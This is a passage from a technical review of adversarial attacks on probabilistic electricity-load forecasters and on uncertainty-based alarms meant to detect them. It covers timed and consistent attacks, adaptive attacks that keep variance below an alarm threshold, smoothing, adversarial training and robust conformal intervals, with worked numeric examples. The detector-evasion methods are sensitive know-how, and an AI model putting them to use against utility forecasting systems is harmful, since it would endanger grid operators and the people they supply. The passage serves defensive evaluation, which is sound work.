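| Austin homes | NI-FGSM | 0.242 | 0.104 | 0.231 | 0.244 |

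Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that timing the attacks multiplied the error by up to 2.17 on the household data and 2.42 on the Austin data. These ratios probably overstate the attack's effect. They cover only the attacked steps, and the paper doesn't give the clean error on the same steps. Intervals are wide at moments that are hard to forecast even without an attack, and many of the attacks fell on demand peaks.

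The effect of ε supports the same conclusion. When ε rises from 0.05 to 0.15 on the household data, the error under the timed FGSM attack rises only from 0.253 to 0.297, while the error under the untimed attack doubles from 0.117 to 0.237. A crude extrapolation to ε = 0 puts the error before any attack above 0.2 on the timed steps and below 0.1 on the untimed steps.

The F1 scores come from a detector that does not use interval width, so they do not measure how well an uncertainty alarm would work. Timing the attacks lowered the score in every test. If 10% of the steps are attacked, a detector that flags every step has an F1 of 0.18, so this detector was close to useless against most of the timed attacks. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues suggest that it still caught many attacks but also flagged many clean steps. That cannot explain the F1 of 0.018. At a 10% attack rate, a score that low means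 the detector missed at least 90% of the attacks.

An attack that really did wait for narrow intervals could use the 3.6 standard deviations of room, but these experiments do not test one.

### Removing other traces

An attack that leaves uncertainty low can still leave other signs. For example, attacking each window separately gives the same reading contradictory values in different windows. Su and colleagues remove this inconsistency by making a single change to each reading, based on the gradients from every window that contains it.

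An attack does less damage if it has to change each reading the same way in every window. Suppose an attacker wants every forecast of the three-reading model to be too high. FGSM would raise the newest and oldest readings in each window and lower the middle one, which adds 0.16 kW to the forecast. But every reading passes through all three positions, so FGSM would raise the same reading in some windows and lower it in others. The best consistent attack raises every reading by 0.1 kW. Because the weights add up to 1.0, each forecast then rises by only 0.10 kW.

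An attack that shifts the whole series evenly barely raises the forecaster's variance, and roughness features and recurrence plots cannot reveal it.

Su and colleagues tested the method on four forecasters with different architectures, changing each reading by at most 10%. The forecasters used 96 past steps to predict the next 96. For comparison, they made earlier attacks consistent by picking one of the contradictory changes at random. The table shows the average increase in mean squared error.

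| Data | Best earlier attack, made consistent | Su and colleagues' method | Their method, built on a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperatures | 6.4% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity use | 8.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

A 25.7% increase in mean squared error corresponds to only about a 12% increase in RMSE. One forecaster accounts for much of the electricity result. Its increase was 55.6%, compared with 15% to 24% for the others.

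The attacker in this experiment uses future readings that a live attacker would not have. Each reading appears in windows that end as many as 95 steps later, and the loss for the last window uses the true values for the 96 steps after it. With hourly data, the attacker therefore needs nearly eight days of future readings to choose one change. A live attacker would have to forecast them, which would probably reduce the damage. Su and colleagues do not measure uncertainty, so their results do not show whether it rises under a consistent attack.

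Fast fluctuations can also reveal an attack, because they disrupt the smooth or periodic pattern of a series. *Fre-CW* adds a penalty for changing the frequency content of the input window. In a test on transformer temperatures, the attacked forecasts averaged 0.198 from the attacker's target, compared with 0.210 without the frequency terms. Those terms also push the forecast itself toward the target, so the improvement does not show that smoother attacks do more damage. The study does not test whether the altered windows are harder to detect.

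### Adding the alarm to the attacker's objective

An attacker who knows the detector can treat the alarm as a constraint:

maximize (f(x + δ) − y)² subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and U(x + δ) ≤ τ

Here f is the forecast, δ the perturbation, U the uncertainty estimate and τ the alarm threshold. These attacks are called adaptive. Naveiro's attack on the supermarket forecast used the same idea against a monitor of forecast errors.

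A forecaster with two inputs shows how the constraint limits an attack. It predicts ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights are independent and each has a mean of 1. The training data determine w₁ well and w₂ poorly, so their variances are 0.01 and 0.25, and the epistemic variance of the forecast is 0.01x₁² + 0.25x₂². The clean input is (1, 1), the clean forecast of 2 is correct, and ε is 0.5.

| Input the forecaster receives | Change in forecast | Epistemic variance |
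|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), no attack | 0 | 0.26 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | +1.0 | 0.585 |
| (1.5, 1) | +0.5 | 0.2725 |
| (1.5, 0.975) | +0.475 | 0.26 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.065 |

Raising both inputs moves the forecast by 1.0 but more than doubles the variance. Raising only the first moves the forecast by 0.5 and increases the variance by about 5%. An attacker who avoids the large increase in variance therefore shifts the forecast half as far. The attacker can keep the variance unchanged by also lowering the second input slightly, which reduces the shift to 0.475.

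An attacker who wants a lower forecast can avoid a high-uncertainty alarm without giving up any of the shift. Lowering both inputs moves the forecast by the full 1.0 and cuts the variance by three quarters, so only an alarm for unusually low uncertainty could catch it. Many forecasters are less asymmetric than this one, but the example shows that how much shift an attacker must give up to evade detection can depend on the direction of the attack.

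Another objective, used by Arce and colleagues, targets the whole predictive distribution. Their attack minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the attacker's target and the forecaster's distribution. To avoid detection, an attacker could choose a target with a false mean and the original variance.

This objective works less well when the attack cannot move the forecast mean all the way to the false mean. For normal distributions, if the target variance is σ_A² and the forecast mean remains a distance g from the target mean, the divergence is smallest when the forecast variance is σ_A² + g². The objective then favors a wider distribution, which could set off the alarm. A direct limit on the variance avoids this problem. The regression attacks that Arce and colleagues ran on whole distributions all targeted a larger variance,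 so they do not show how well a stealthy version would work.

An attacker may not need full knowledge of the model. In one test, a small Bayesian neural network predicts a wine's value from 11 chemical measurements, and the attacker tries to raise the prediction from about 1.4 to 3. With ε = 0.5, an attacker who did not know the network's architecture came about as close to the target as one who knew everything. An attacker with a third of the training data missed it by 0.73. One who knew only the seven most predictive measurements missed by 0.43, compared with 1.36 for one who knew only the seven least predictive. Keeping the model secret is therefore a weak defense if the attacker can get similar data.

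### What happened to uncertainty alarms on classifiers

Most of the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an early detector, based on dropout variance, that caught 96% of attacks on small color photographs, with false alarms on 1% of clean images. An attack that also pushed the variance below the detection threshold then succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed notably large perturbations. In a later attack, the classifier had to assign the altered image to the wrong class with at least 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than it had for the original.

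Ledda and colleagues studied attackers who care only about the uncertainty and not about whether the answer is wrong:

minimize γ · U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

The attack makes the classifier overconfident when γ = 1 and underconfident when γ = −1. The experiments covered only the overconfidence attack, which left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged but sharply reduced the uncertainty. When the attack also altered images of unfamiliar objects, its strongest versions made a filter reject ordinary images before the unfamiliar ones.

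Deep ensembles were the easiest to manipulate. An ensemble of five networks and a dropout network started with similar uncertainty, but at the largest ε, the attacks cut the ensemble's variance to about 10⁻⁶ and the dropout network's to about 10⁻⁴. This may be because the ensemble's five networks are fixed, so the attacker can compute exactly how to make them agree. Dropout draws new masks for every forecast, so the attack has to work on masks the attacker has not seen. Ledda and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles would be more robust, though they would need more computation.

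An attack on a classifier can also lower uncertainty even when it isn't designed to. Ledda and colleagues found that uncertainty first rises as the attack pushes the image toward the boundary between two classes, then falls as the image moves deeper into the wrong class. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affects detection.

The test mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, a perfect detector scores 87.5, a random one 50 and the worst one 12.5. The table gives the scores on handwritten digits. PGD targets only accuracy, while PGD+ targets accuracy first and then uncertainty.

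| How the classifier learns its weights | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |

Detection mostly works against FGSM, though the scores are high partly because FGSM left some images correctly classified, which is how one score can exceed 87.5. Against PGD, three of the four classifiers do worse than chance, even though PGD is not designed to reduce uncertainty. The exception is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the posterior almost exactly but is practical only for small networks. Its score stays above 50 on digits, but on images of clothing it falls to 47.7 under PGD and 41.3 under PGD+.

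These results weaken the earlier evidence for using uncertainty to detect attacks. Feng and colleagues point out that Rawat and colleagues used only FGSM. Feng's group also reran a well-known dropout experiment on photographs of cats and dogs and, after correcting errors in its code, found that detection was no better than chance.

Forecasters might not fail the way classifiers do, because a forecast has no class boundary to cross. But saturated tanh units can cause a similar collapse in variance. Dera and colleagues tested only a coarse version of BIM, which is a poor test of whether a finer attack would cause that collapse.

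Feng and colleagues also warn about how researchers attack models with random weights. For convex losses, they recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction, not the average loss over many draws of the weights. This matters for forecasters because, for squared error,

E[(f_W(x) − y)²] = (E[f_W(x)] − y)² + Var(f_W(x))

Raising the variance increases the average loss, so testing against an attack that maximizes the average loss makes the detector look better than it is. In the two-input example, raising both inputs gives an average loss of 1.585 and lowering them gives 1.065, although both attacks move the forecast by 1.0. An attacker who maximizes the average loss would raise the inputs, which more than doubles the variance, but one who maximizes the loss of the average forecast would have no reason to prefer that attack.

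### The theoretical case for Bayesian robustness

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical argument that Bayesian networks should resist these attacks. It considers data that lie on a flat surface within the space of possible inputs. Inputs off this surface never appear in training, so the data do not determine how the network should respond to them. One plausible set of weights may raise the output when the input moves off the surface, while another lowers it by the same amount. The paper proves that, for an infinitely wide network with independent normal priors, these responses cancel exactly on average. The expected gradient perpendicular to the surface is therefore zero, so a gradient-based attack cannot use it to choose a direction off the surface. The proof covers both regression and classification.

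For example, suppose the earlier forecaster is trained on pairs of exactly equal readings instead of almost equal ones, so the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. A perpendicular attack raises one reading and lowers the other, such as from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.8). The data don't constrain w₁ − w₂, so its average stays at zero and the mean forecast does not move. The forecasts still vary between draws of the weights, and the epistemic variance rises from 0.01 to 0.034. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the average gradient vanishes but its variance does not. In this ideal case, the attack would be harmless and could be detected from the rise in variance.

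An attack along the line, such as raising both readings by 0.2, moves the forecast by 0.2 if w₁ + w₂ has a mean of 1, but raises the variance only from 0.01 to 0.0144. The network has to respond to such a change because a real rise in the load looks the same. The loss gradient along the surface disappears only if the model predicts perfectly there, which no forecaster can do when the future is partly random. The theory therefore gives no protection against the uniform shifts that Su and colleagues' constraint can produce.

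Real forecasters also break the assumptions behind the perpendicular result:

- Their networks have a finite width, and most use an approximation of the posterior such as dropout or Bayes by Backprop. The proof assumes an infinite width and the true posterior.
- Measured windows contain noise and seldom lie on a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, but noise in every direction would leave no perpendicular direction at all.
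- The cancellation is an average over the whole posterior, and a forecaster that uses 20 draws has a small gradient left over. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full step of ε however small the remainder is.
- The proof describes the gradient at a clean input. After the first step of an iterative attack, the input may have left the surface, and the average gradient there need not be zero.

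Feng and colleagues repeated the classifier experiments that had seemed to confirm the theory and found far lower accuracy. The published accuracy of a Bayesian digit classifier under PGD was 97.0% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% with Bayes by Backprop, but they got 2.19% and 0.07%. The original code had averaged the gradients of separate draws, and numerical overflow had set many of those gradients to zero, so the attack barely changed the images. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the proof. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that carefully designed attacks easily fool detectors based on Bayesian uncertainty.

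### Undetected damage

A high detection rate against FGSM is weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who adapts. A more useful measure is undetected damage, the largest forecast error an attacker can cause without raising the alarm. In the two-input example, the clean forecast is correct, so the error equals the change in the forecast. The table shows how undetected damage depends on the threshold when the attacker wants a higher forecast.

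| Alarm sounds when the variance exceeds | Catches the full attack, (1.5, 1.5)? | Undetected damage |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.55 |
| 0.2725 | Yes | 0.50 |

All three thresholds catch the full attack every time, so a test with plain FGSM would show no difference between them. But with a threshold of 0.40, an adaptive attacker can still do 73% of the original damage undetected. Lowering the threshold to 0.2725 reduces this to 50%, but that threshold is only 5% above the clean variance and would cause many false alarms. Studies should therefore report undetected damage at a stated false-alarm rate.

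An alarm that sounds only when variance is high does not limit the downward attack, whose undetected damage stays at 1.00. If the alarm also sounds when variance falls below 0.15, the downward attack can do at most 0.73 in undetected damage, about the same as the upward attack with a threshold of 0.40.

Undetected damage is also easier to act on than an AUROC because it has the same units as the forecast. A utility with 0.33 kW in reserve can cover an undetected error of 0.2 kW but not one of 0.7 kW. If the alarm cannot keep undetected error below the reserve, the utility has to hold more reserve or find another way to check its data.

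No simple formula gives the exact damage that the worst undetected attack can do to a neural network's output. Searching for that attack gives only a lower bound on the damage, because a better search might find something worse. Weak attacks therefore make a detector look safer than it is, as they did for the Bayesian classifiers. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the gradients have not vanished, increasing ε to see whether the model eventually breaks, and attacking accuracy and uncertainty together. The same checks would suit forecasters, with forecast error in place of accuracy.

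## Training and smoothing methods that protect the uncertainty estimate

Making the forecaster harder to attack can reduce undetected damage without improving the alarm. The usual methods average forecasts over noisy copies of the input or train the forecaster on altered windows. Both aim to keep the forecast steady when the input changes slightly, but they may keep the uncertainty estimate just as steady and cause the alarm to miss attacks it used to catch.

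This trade is worthwhile only if the method removes enough damage. In the two-input example, the full attack moved the forecast by 1.0, and an alarm with a threshold of 0.30 limited undetected attacks to 0.55. If a defense stops that alarm from ever firing but halves the effect of the full attack, undetected damage falls to 0.50. If it removes only 30% of the effect, undetected damage rises to 0.70. Studies of these defenses therefore need to report both the error and the uncertainty under attack, but the forecasting studies mostly report the error.

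### Averaging over noisy inputs

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* adapts randomized smoothing, a defense for image classifiers, to probabilistic forecasters. The attacker wants to move the mean forecast at a chosen set of future steps H as far as possible:

maximize ‖E[Y_H | x + δ] − E[Y_H | x]‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ η

Here Y_H is the forecast at those steps and η limits the overall size of the perturbation. Smoothing needs no retraining and works in three steps:

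1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every reading in the window.
2. Draw one forecast path from the original model for the noisy window.
3. Repeat with new noise many times and treat all the paths together as the forecast.

The method comes with a guarantee about the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions. For a small perturbation, the distance between the clean and attacked forecasts is at most about

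(‖δ‖/λ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

where λ is the standard deviation of the added noise, G is the cumulative distribution of the smoothed forecast, and φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the bound is s‖δ‖/λ.

This guarantee covers the spread of the forecast as well as its mean. Two normal distributions whose standard deviations differ by 0.1 kW are at least 0.08 kW apart, wherever their means lie. A tight bound therefore protects a utility that sets its reserve from the spread, but it also limits how much an attack can increase the spread, which leaves a spread-based alarm with a smaller change to detect.

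The bound can be loose. Suppose the three-reading forecaster has a predictive standard deviation of 0.2 kW and we add noise of 0.1 kW to each reading. The smoothed standard deviation is 0.225 kW, and the bound on how far the hand-worked FGSM attack can move the distribution is 0.39 kW. The attack moves it by 0.16 kW, the same as before smoothing, because the noise averages out of a linear forecast. Smoothing can reduce the damage only if the forecaster is non-linear.

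The experiments used DeepAR. On M4-Daily, a collection of daily series, it forecast 14 days from a 56-day window. The smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 50% of each reading. A second defense, random training, added 10% noise to the training data instead. The limit η applies to relative changes, so η = 1 lets the attacker change all 56 readings by about 13% each, or one reading by 100%. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the sum of the true values.

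| Day attacked | η | No defense | Smoothing | Random training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| First | 0.6 | 25.4 | 22.6 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| First | 1.0 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 24.7 | 23.6 |
| First | 1.4 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| Fourteenth | 0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Fourteenth | 0.6 | 24.7 | 20.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Fourteenth | 1.0 | 37.6 | 32.7 | 21.9 | 19.4 |
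| Fourteenth | 1.4 | 44.2 | 39.2 | 49.3 | 41.5 |

Smoothing alone removes only 7% to 15% of the error at η = 0.6 and 1.0, and it raises the clean first-day error by 44%. Random training works much better against medium attacks, cutting the fourteenth-day error at η = 0.6 by two thirds. It raises the clean first-day error by a similar amount to smoothing but slightly lowers the clean fourteenth-day error. Under the strongest attack, its fourteenth-day error is higher than with no defense.

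Results on other data also depend on the amount of noise. On road traffic, 50% noise raised the error on clean data for the first hour from 14.6% to 19.6%. On electricity use, smoothing with 10% noise did not raise the error on clean data, but it barely changed the error under attack.

### What smoothing does to the spread

These results cover only point-forecast error, but the law of total variance shows how smoothing should affect the spread. The smoothed variance is the average predictive variance over the noisy copies plus the variance of their mean forecasts. The second term is there even without an attack, so smoothing usually makes the forecast look less certain.

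For a linear forecaster with relative noise λ, the second part of the predictive variance is λ² Σ(wᵢxᵢ)². On the clean three-reading window, 10% noise makes this part 0.057, which is more than the forecaster's own variance of 0.04. With 50% noise it is 1.44, and the predictive standard deviation grows from 0.2 kW without noise to 1.2 kW. The increase would be much smaller for a forecaster that spreads its weight over 56 readings, because more of the noise would cancel.

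This formula has the same form as the dropout variance of a linear forecaster, so the hand-worked attacks change its value by the same 7% or so, up or down. In a non-linear network, the value roughly measures how steeply the forecast changes near the window, and could rise sharply if an attack moved the window to a steep region. Smoothing might therefore create a warning signal that the original forecaster lacked. But the experiments drew 100 paths per forecast, which gives a variance estimate a standard error of about 14%, too large to reveal a 7% rise in one window.

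Random training should widen DeepAR's forecasts too, because it adds noise to the targets as well as the inputs, and DeepAR fits its standard deviation σ to its training errors. For a target near 2.3 kW, 10% noise adds 0.053 kW² to the variance and raises the learned σ from 0.2 to about 0.3 kW.

Another variant protects against a corrupted new reading by adding noise to the future steps and feeding the average forecast back into the model instead of individual draws. The spread then includes the noise level λ that the operator chose in place of the model's own uncertainty about the first step. In the earlier example, where each forecast is *a* times the previous value, the variance two steps ahead changes from σ²(1 + a²) to σ² + a²λ².

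On M4-Daily, doubling the newest reading changed the later forecasts by 26.9% without a defense, 18.5% with this variant and 9.7% with random training. A real doubling in demand ought to change the forecast, so a smaller change is not always better.

### Several series, and training on attacks

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* extends smoothing to forecasters of several related series. Its guarantee holds for perturbations of any size:

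maxᵣ |G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ √d · ‖δ‖/λ

G and G_δ are the cumulative distributions of the smoothed forecast before and after the attack, and d is the number of series. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information once ‖δ‖ reaches λ/√d. With ten series, changing one reading by about a third of the noise level is enough to reach that limit. The attacks on other series described earlier could change each reading by half the largest past value, which is well above the limit at any practical noise level.

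The paper is also inconsistent about how it combines the noisy forecasts. Its definition mixes their distributions, as in the single-series method, but its printed procedure averages the sampled forecasts. Both give the same mean, but for the three-reading forecaster with 10% noise, mixing gives a standard deviation of 0.31 kW, while averaging 100 draws gives 0.03 kW. An operator who treated 0.03 kW as the forecast's uncertainty would hold far too little reserve.

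The paper's other defense, called mini-max training, alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed and train an attack generator to raise the squared error.
2. Hold the generator fixed and train the forecaster to give the true values a high likelihood on the altered windows.

The generator has no information about which series a real attacker will target. The table gives the quantile loss when the attacker may alter every series except the targets. The targets are one of the ten series in the electricity dataset and two of the ten in the traffic dataset. The smoothed model is the noise-trained model with smoothing added after training.

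| Data and attack | No defense | Noise in training | Noise and smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, deterministic | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
| Traffic, deterministic | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Traffic, probabilistic | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.191 |

On the traffic dataset, mini-max training almost eliminates the effect of the attacks, and its clean loss is 0.184. It is less reliable on the electricity dataset. When the probabilistic attack could alter only three series, the mini-max model's loss was 0.808, compared with 0.725 for the undefended model.

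Unlike noise and smoothing, the second step of this training rewards the forecaster for raising its σ under attack. Suppose the error variance is 0.04 on clean windows, and attacks that the forecaster cannot resist shift its forecasts by 0.16 kW, for a mean squared error of 0.0656. If half the training windows contain attacks and the network can recognize them, it learns a standard deviation of 0.20 kW for clean windows and 0.26 kW for attacked ones. If it cannot recognize them, it learns 0.23 kW for both, which matches its average error but cannot be used to detect attacks. Training on attacks can therefore support premise P2 only where P1 already holds. We cannot tell from the reported quantile losses which case occurred.

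### Adversarial training and the range of uncertainty

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) asked whether it also protects image classifiers against attacks on the uncertainty estimate. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. For each image, they searched for the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce within ε, and called the gap between them the uncertainty span.

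Their theoretical argument considers two classes and an image that belongs to the first with probability z. Ordinary training has its lowest loss when the predicted probability α equals z. If an attacker can always move the prediction by β toward the wrong class, the loss becomes

−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β)

and the minimum moves to α = z − β(2z − 1). For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the classifier should predict 0.74. Its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57, close to the maximum of 0.69, so adversarial training makes it less confident even on clean images.

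Ledda and colleagues draw two conclusions about the span. To raise the entropy to its maximum, an attacker has to reach the boundary between the classes, which adversarial training makes harder. To lower the entropy to a given level, the attacker has to reduce it by more, because the entropy starts higher. The second conclusion seems weaker, since a high starting point does not limit how far or how easily the entropy can fall. The formula also treats β as fixed, although it depends on the trained network. The theory assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and Ledda and colleagues offer it as a guide rather than a final account.

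They tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers from a public collection. The average span ran from 0.34 to 0.92 for photographs in ten classes and from 1.35 to 2.27 for photographs in 1,000 classes, leaving out one network whose gradients probably misdirected the attack. An attacker could still move the entropy across roughly 15% to 40% of its full range. Because all 23 networks were adversarially trained, the ranking does not show how much that training narrowed the span.

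A narrow span is also not enough to make an estimate useful, since an estimate that never changed would have a span of zero. The network with the narrowest reliable span had an average confidence on clean images 39 percentage points below its accuracy.

One experiment comes closer to testing entropy as an alarm. It used entropy to separate familiar objects from similar but unfamiliar ones, and the attacker lowered the entropy on the unfamiliar images. The AUROC fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 in five networks, and to 0.35 in a sixth. An AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation. Entropy would be a poor alarm at that level, because a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues still count this as robustness because undefended classifiers had failed completely in their earlier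 work. In the journal version, they extend the tests to a network that labels each part of an image.

### What would have to hold for forecasts

Forecasters trained on a likelihood should lose confidence too. Suppose the clean error e is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 kW, and an attacker who knows the outcome always pushes the forecast 0.16 kW further from that outcome. The size of the error becomes |e| + 0.16, which raises the mean squared error from 0.04 to 0.117. If the forecaster trains only on attacked windows, its best constant σ is 0.34 kW. A utility that covers 95% of outcomes would then hold 0.56 kW in reserve instead of 0.33 kW every hour, even when no one attacks.

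Protecting the uncertainty estimate is harder to carry over from classifiers to forecasters. A classifier computes its entropy from the same probabilities as its answer, so training that steadies the probabilities steadies both. DeepAR computes its mean and σ with separate output weights, so training against attacks on the squared error can steady the mean but leave σ easy to move. The training attacks would have to target σ too, for example by raising the full likelihood loss or by pushing σ directly up and down. They would also have to include the perturbations a real attacker can make, such as changes to related series and changes that stay consistent across overlapping windows.

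Ledda and colleagues tested only the entropy of single networks with fixed weights, so their results do not cover the epistemic uncertainty estimated by dropout, ensembles or TRUST networks.

*Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2022) develops a Bayesian training method for electricity forecasters and reports a proof that it improves robustness against attackers with various aims without making ordinary forecasts worse. In the paper's experiments, a faster approximation was still more robust than four other defenses. A steadier forecast could come with either more or less disagreement between the forecasts from different plausible weights. In the ideal case that Bortolussi and colleagues analyzed, the average forecast does not change while the variance rises, which is the best result for an operator. An evaluation of Bayesian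 training for detection would have to measure both the variance and the error on the same attacked windows.

### Why intervals lose their coverage

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction depends on exchangeable data. An attacker who alters only the new windows makes the forecast errors on them larger than those in the calibration set, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose the three-reading forecaster has normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 kW. Calibration on clean data gives a 90% interval of ±0.33 kW. The upward attack at ε = 0.1 kW shifts every forecast by 0.16 kW, and coverage falls to 79%. At ε = 0.2 kW, coverage falls to 52%. The width never changes, so the operator gets no warning from the interval. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports the same kind of failure for classifiers, where imperceptible changes to the test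 inputs drastically reduce coverage.

The simplest remedy is to apply the same attack to the calibration data, which can restore exchangeability with the test data. In the example, the interval widens to ±0.42 kW and covers 90% of outcomes under the attack. It covers 96% on clean days, when it is wider than necessary, but only 69% if the attacker doubles ε.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, tried this remedy on image classifiers. A conformal classifier outputs a set of classes that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. With ordinary networks, the sets averaged 1.03 classes out of ten and 2.39 out of 100 on clean images. Under strong attack, they kept their coverage but contained nearly all the classes. The attacked sets were informative only with adversarially trained networks, where they averaged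 2.5 classes out of ten and 14.3 out of 100.

Higher accuracy under attack did not always mean less uncertainty. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, one improved form of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.3% to 24.0%, but the average prediction set grew from 17.8 to 25.0 classes. Liu and colleagues reduced set sizes with two changes to training. One penalizes high entropy. The other gives extra weight to images whose correct class ranks near the top but not first, and it cut the average set from 14.3 classes to 11.6.

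The entropy penalty works against the effect that Ledda and colleagues credit with protecting the uncertainty estimate. When Liu and colleagues attacked by maximizing entropy, the penalized network still had smaller sets than the standard one (21.8 classes against 23.8). Because that attack makes a network look less certain, an attack that makes it look more certain would be the harder test for a network trained to have low entropy.

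Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the operator knows the attack in advance.

### Intervals that hold against any attack within a limit

Robust conformal prediction limits the size of an attack but makes no assumption about which attack is used. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines a robust prediction set as one that keeps its coverage under every perturbation within ε. The method replaces each score with a lower bound on the scores of all inputs within ε of the observed one. For a forecast scored by its absolute error, this extends the interval at each end by the furthest the forecast could have moved.

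For the three-reading forecaster, that distance is 1.6ε. The interval grows from ±0.33 to ±0.49 kW when ε = 0.1 kW, and to ±0.65 kW when ε = 0.2 kW. The exact distance is hard to compute for a deep network. One solution is to build the network so that its output cannot change faster than a known rate. Another is to use verification software to calculate proven limits on the output for all inputs in a region. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes VRCP, a method of this second kind, as extending to regression.

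*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) instead adds random noise to each input once. Noise limits how much any small attack can change the probability that the set covers the truth. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation λ and a perturbation of overall size r, a coverage probability of p can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/λ)

To keep 90% coverage when r equals λ, the operator therefore has to target 98.9% on clean data. The paper states that the guarantee applies unchanged to regression and calls it very conservative because it uses no information about the scores or the inputs.

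We can compare the methods on the three-reading forecaster with ε = 0.1 kW. The noise method here uses λ = 0.173 kW, the overall size of the perturbation.

| Method | Interval (kW) | Coverage, clean | Coverage, upward FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on clean data | ±0.33 | 90% | 79% |
| Calibration on the same attack | ±0.42 | 96% | 90% |
| Extension by the largest movement | ±0.49 | 99% | 95% |
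| Added noise | ±0.68 | 99% | 97% |

The last two methods exceed 90% here because they must also cover worse attacks. For example, if an attacker knew each outcome and always pushed the forecast away from it, the extended interval would cover exactly 90%. No study appears to report how wide robust intervals are for attacked neural forecasters, so it is unclear whether utilities could afford the extra reserve.

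These guarantees still assume that the clean data are exchangeable, but overlapping forecast windows generally aren't. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists work on guarantees for data that arrive in sequence, which may suit forecasting better.

In the linear example, a robust interval has the same width for every window, attacked or not, so it limits the harm from an attack but doesn't reveal one. In a non-linear forecaster, the width could vary with how far small changes to each window might move the forecast, but a wide interval would mean that the forecast is easy to attack there, not that someone has attacked it. Accurate intervals can also help attackers. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, who time their attacks by interval width, note that better calibration makes the width a more reliable signal of when to attack.
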